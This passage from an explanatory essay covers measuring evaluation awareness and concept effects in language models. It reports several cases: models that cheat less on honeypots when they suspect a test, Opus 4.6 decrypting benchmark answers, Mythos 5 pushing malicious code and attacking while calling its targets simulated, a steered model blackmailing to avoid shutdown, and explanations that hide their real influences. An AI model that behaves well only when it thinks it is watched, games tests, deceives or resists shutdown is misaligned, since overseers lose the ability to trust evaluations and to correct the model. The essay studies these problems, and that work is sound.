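The model acted harmfully more than twice as often when it was not suspicious. If suspicion causes this difference, and ordinary use offers the same temptations, the model would act harmfully in about 28.6% of such cases, compared with 20% in the tests. Neither ratio provides this estimate, which anyone deciding whether to release the model needs.

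Detector errors affect the two ratios very differently. The next table assumes that the detector finds 90% of real cases:

| False-positive rate | Ratio against all tests | Ratio against ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.09 | 30 |
| 1% | 1.09 | 19.6 |
| 5% | 1.08 | 8.4 |

Small samples also affect the ordinary-use ratio most. If the 2% came from 4 of 200 transcripts, its 95% interval would run from 0.6% to 5%. Even with a perfect detector, the true ratio behind the estimate of 30 could then be anywhere from about 12 to 110.

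### What the published figures compare

Developers and testers disagree about real cases of this kind. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the model pressed a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness of the evaluation.

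Most of the published figures show only how often a model suspects a test. The 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 can be compared with figures for earlier models in Anthropic's audits, but not with the 55% in the invented audit, because the judge's cut-off excludes transcripts in which the model noticed the test but did nothing about it. cheema considers even how often awareness occurs unclear, because of confusing wording and incomplete results in the system card. Computing either ratio would also require separate shares for good and bad conduct, and a share for ordinary use.

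UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, a higher figure. This is strong evidence that the model found the test suspicious. But only 40 of every 1,000 transcripts would lack the concept, which leaves very few for comparing the model's conduct with and without it. No behaviour in such a test could have a ratio above about 1.04 with suspicion.

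The choice of detector also matters. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis from the policy institute IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for its predecessor. If both figures describe the same kind of interaction, someone who reads only the model's words would catch about 3% of the cases where Opus 4.6 recognised a test, compared with 15% for the older model. That reader would conclude that recognition had fallen to about a fifth of its earlier level, although it had risen.

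#### Changing the suspicion

In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), of the testing group Apollo Research, reports that removing models' awareness of evaluation increased covert harmful behaviour and that injecting it reduced such behaviour. Hobbhahn also reports that awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Only the interventions support a causal claim, because they compare the same kind of model with and without the concept, whereas the rise is a comparison between different models.

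In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, an environment that offers an easy chance to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt opened with one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
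| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line lowered Fable 5.2's cheating by 27 percentage points. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result bears on the effect that cheema found missing from the system card. The effect of suspicion could be larger than 27 points, since the model may sometimes have suspected a test without the line. But peralice calls the work very tentative, used one honeypot, and chose the line because it had been the most informative change in earlier tests. The model also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so a low cheating rate on recognisable traps would not reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere.

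Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better, either. In Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on alignment training, cites Google DeepMind researchers who found that the effect depended on what Gemini thought an artificial scenario was for. When Gemini treated the scenario as a puzzle or a hacking game, it took more unethical actions. A single score for "being tested" would average over these cases and could be near zero even if suspicion had strong effects in both directions.

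A model's stated suspicion that it is being tested may also be an excuse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. If the model decides to attack and only then calls the situation a test, the concept and the outcome will occur together even though the suspicion came after the decision. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

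### How far a label holds

All of these claims assume that a detector works equally well wherever people use it. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this for automatic labels of sparse autoencoder latents. The test uses Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A fixed rule converts one script into the other, so the script can change while the language, wording and meaning stay the same.

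Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and added a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence for each. Native speakers checked the paraphrases. The study used the language model Gemma-3-27B and autoencoders with 16,384 latents, and counted a latent as active if its activation on the last token was above zero. Of the latents active on either an English sentence or its Russian paraphrase, 39% were active on both, averaged over the layers, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. Many latents therefore seem to track meaning across languages.

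To test individual labels, Karne selected latents that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content rather than language or style. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents. A miss means such a latent was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian, reworded | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
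|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the 95% interval was 5.8% to 9.0% for English and 30.7% to 38.6% for Serbian Cyrillic. Cyrillic sentences had 1.35 times as many misses as the same sentences in Latin script (interval 1.23 to 1.48). At layer 16, the two scripts were indistinguishable. One latent labelled "Olympic athletes" was inactive on the Serbian Cyrillic form of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but active on the other three forms.

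Misses vary with the likely amount of training text. English accounts for 40–45% of web pages in a large public crawl, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. Labels from a second language model gave nearly the same ratio between the scripts, so the weakness is probably in the latents rather than in one labeller's descriptions.

Karne selected latents that were active on English and Russian, so the gap between English and Serbian is an upper bound. That selection doesn't explain the difference between the two Serbian scripts. When the expected latent doesn't activate, another with a broader meaning may sometimes activate in its place. Karne tested the labels only on Gemma models.

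Such misses can make a safety monitor show a false difference between groups of users. Suppose 10% of conversations in both English and Serbian Cyrillic involve deception, and the "deception" latent has the miss rates of layer 53. The monitor would report 9.3% in English and 6.5% in Serbian Cyrillic. Nobody could detect the error from the label or from more English examples.

### Whether the model uses the concept

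A concept with no effect can get a high score even if its detector makes no mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts ask a model to play a con artist. A latent labelled "deception" is active on 90 of these, and the model gives false answers to 80. On the other 9,900 prompts, the latent is active on 99 and the model gives 99 false answers. Within each group, the latent and the false answers are unrelated.

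Over all 10,000 prompts, the latent is active on 189, the model gives 179 false answers, and both happen on 73. If the two were independent, we would expect them to coincide on about 3.4 prompts, so the PMI is 4.4 bits, and the association would pass any significance test. But if the instruction to play a con artist causes the false answers through a mechanism that doesn't involve the latent, the model would still give all 179 with the latent switched off. PMI can also understate a latent's importance. A latent that is active on every prompt has a PMI of 0 with every outcome, although the model might be useless without it.

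The invented audit has the same weakness. Suppose half of its scenarios are crude, such as a stranger offering money for a poison recipe, and half are subtle:

| Scenario | "Being tested" | Declined | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| crude | present | 384 of 400 | 96% |
| crude | absent | 96 of 100 | 96% |
| subtle | present | 96 of 150 | 64% |
| subtle | absent | 224 of 350 | 64% |

These rows add up to the same totals as before, but suspicion makes no difference within either kind of scenario. Crude scenarios arouse suspicion and are also easy to decline. The estimate of 28.6% harmful acts in ordinary use would then be baseless. The true rate could be between 4% and 36%, depending on how many of the temptations are crude.

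#### Causal concept effects

A causal concept effect compares a model's outputs after someone sets the concept to one value and then to another. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, use two versions. In both, f is the model's list of probabilities for the possible answers:

average effect = (mean of f with the concept set to c′) − (mean of f with the concept set to c)

individual effect = f(changed text) − f(original text)

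Adding a concept to texts is different from selecting texts that already have it. In the audit, selecting transcripts that show suspicion also selects for crude scenarios. Adding a sentence about testing to every scenario would not change the mix of crude and subtle scenarios.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to models' explanations of their own answers. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was more qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. More than 80% of its explanations mentioned traits or skills and more than 60% mentioned age, but none mentioned gender.

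They measure a concept's effect by comparing the answers to the changed question with the answers to the original one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same formula as for the surprise of a single answer. If a concept has several alternative values, they average over them. For the nurses, the older candidate's probability rises from 26% to 70%, so the effect of gender is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.26) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.74) = 0.61 bits. The divergence is never negative, so a reader needs the percentages to learn whom the model favours.

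The full method works as follows:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and plausible alternative values for each.
2. It rewrites the question to change or remove one concept at a time.
3. The tested model answers each version several times, and a statistical model pools the results across questions about similar concepts, because a few answers per question give unstable estimates.
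4. The second model records how often the explanations present each concept as an influence.
5. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and the rates at which the explanations cite them.

On questions about social bias, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave explanations that hid the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, the models made misleading claims about which evidence had affected their answers. The pattern of errors is more useful than the score, because the score is a correlation and doesn't change when every rate rises by the same amount. A model that cited all concepts far too often could therefore still score 1. The method also relies on a second model to change one concept and nothing else.

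#### A benchmark with known effects

LIBERTy tests explanation methods on texts for which the effects are known. Toker and colleagues write a causal model, a set of equations for how some concepts influence others, plus random noise. A language model turns each set of concept values into a text, such as a CV. To change a concept, they set its new value, recompute every concept that depends on it, and generate the text again with the same noise, template and writing persona.

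LIBERTy and Walk the Talk define a concept's effect differently. If a candidate's education affects their work experience, changing education in LIBERTy also changes the experience on the CV, whereas Walk the Talk would keep the experience fixed. A concept could have a large effect by one definition and none by the other, so a claim about "the causal effect of education" is incomplete unless it specifies whether other concepts change too.

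The benchmark covers disease detection, CV screening and the prediction of workplace violence. One of its measures, order-faithfulness, checks how often a method ranks two changes correctly, separately for each possible answer. This measure suits scores on arbitrary scales, since a method that reports bits and one that reports percentage points can both rank the changes correctly.

Across five models, Toker and colleagues found that all the methods had considerable room for improvement. They also measured how strongly the models reacted and found that some, including GPT-4o, were barely sensitive to demographic concepts, which may be a result of post-training. The texts are synthetic, so a good result on generated CVs doesn't guarantee one on real CVs.

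### Changing the inside of the model

Researchers can also intervene on a latent or feature directly. In the May 2026 note with the two features for green, Anthropic tried to predict which of several similar features would change an answer. It ranked the later features that each candidate influences, giving more weight to pairs that are often active together. The connections from one green feature led to numerical colour codes, and those from the other led to colour names.

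In the test on ten groups of similar features, this information improved the ranking (0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing):

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| texts that most activate it | 0.457 |
| those texts and the output words it promotes | 0.446 |
| those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| all three | 0.355 |

The connections helped more than the output words did, but even the best score is closer to chance than to a perfect score, so reading descriptions cannot replace the intervention.

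The same note describes a test in which an assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. The researchers found several similar features for "desperation", and turning up one of them made the model blackmail. Turning up the others did not, and their connections led to features for talking about desperation. The experiment shows that amplifying the one feature can produce blackmail, but not whether the feature does so at its normal strength, or whether the change worked through desperation or by weakening the model's recognition of the test.

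Removing a latent may not have the same effect in one prompt as in another. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*) removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for possible next words changed. They used the language model Gemma-2-2B and three kinds of autoencoder with about 65,000 latents each. Few latents pushed the output in one consistent direction. Latents tied to facts, such as a city's country, had more orderly effects than latents that help copy a word or follow a rule given in the prompt.

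The choice of causal measure also matters. If a latent raises the probability of an answer by 30 percentage points in half of the prompts and lowers it by 30 in the other half, its average effect is zero. Matton and colleagues' divergence would be well above zero, because it doesn't depend on the direction of the change.

### The case for association

Measuring associations takes far fewer replies than running interventions. The 10,000 replies in the running example can be used to score any number of concepts. Testing 5,000 concepts by editing 100 documents for each would take another 500,000 replies, while testing only the 50 highest-scoring concepts would take 5,000. Nobody could run an intervention for each of the 1.9 billion pairs of latents in a large autoencoder. A search for associations found Tulu-3's phrase before anyone tested what triggers it.

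A latent can be useful for monitoring without causing deception, as long as it predicts deception in the conversations being monitored. The latent in the con artist example might work for this, even though switching it off changes nothing. But an auditor who wants to remove the deception has to find what causes it.

Careful comparisons of existing texts can also approximate a causal effect. In LIBERTy, the best methods overall were matching methods, which look for another text that resembles the original apart from the concept and compare the model's outputs for the two. These methods depend on good matches, so the audit's crude and subtle scenarios would mislead a matching method too, unless it distinguished the two kinds.

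In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that should be useful sooner. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Investigations of incidents also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Like a latent, a written description of an activation serves as a detector, so its misses and false alarms need to be measured too.

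### What a report should state

A reader can check a safety claim based on a relevance score if the report contains six items. The right-hand column shows what the invented audit could supply:

| Item | Example from the audit |
|---|---|
| raw counts | the model declined in 480 of 550 transcripts with suspicion and 320 of 450 without |
| interval | a difference of 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 11 to 21 |
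| number of concepts searched | one, chosen before the audit, or the best of 5,000 |
| detector error | misses and false positives on hand-checked transcripts, separately for tests and ordinary use |
| baseline | all test transcripts, with the 2% for ordinary use reported separately |
| causal check | the rate of declining when the same scenarios run with and without a cue that they are tests |

The interval is valid only if the transcripts are independent. If the 1,000 transcripts came from only 20 scenarios, the auditor should resample whole scenarios, much as Karne resampled whole latents, which would probably widen the interval.

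The report should give the baseline in the same sentence as the score, because changing the baseline can change the conclusion, as it did in the credit study. If nobody has run a causal check, the report can still state that suspicion and declining occurred together in the tests, but not that suspicion caused the declining.
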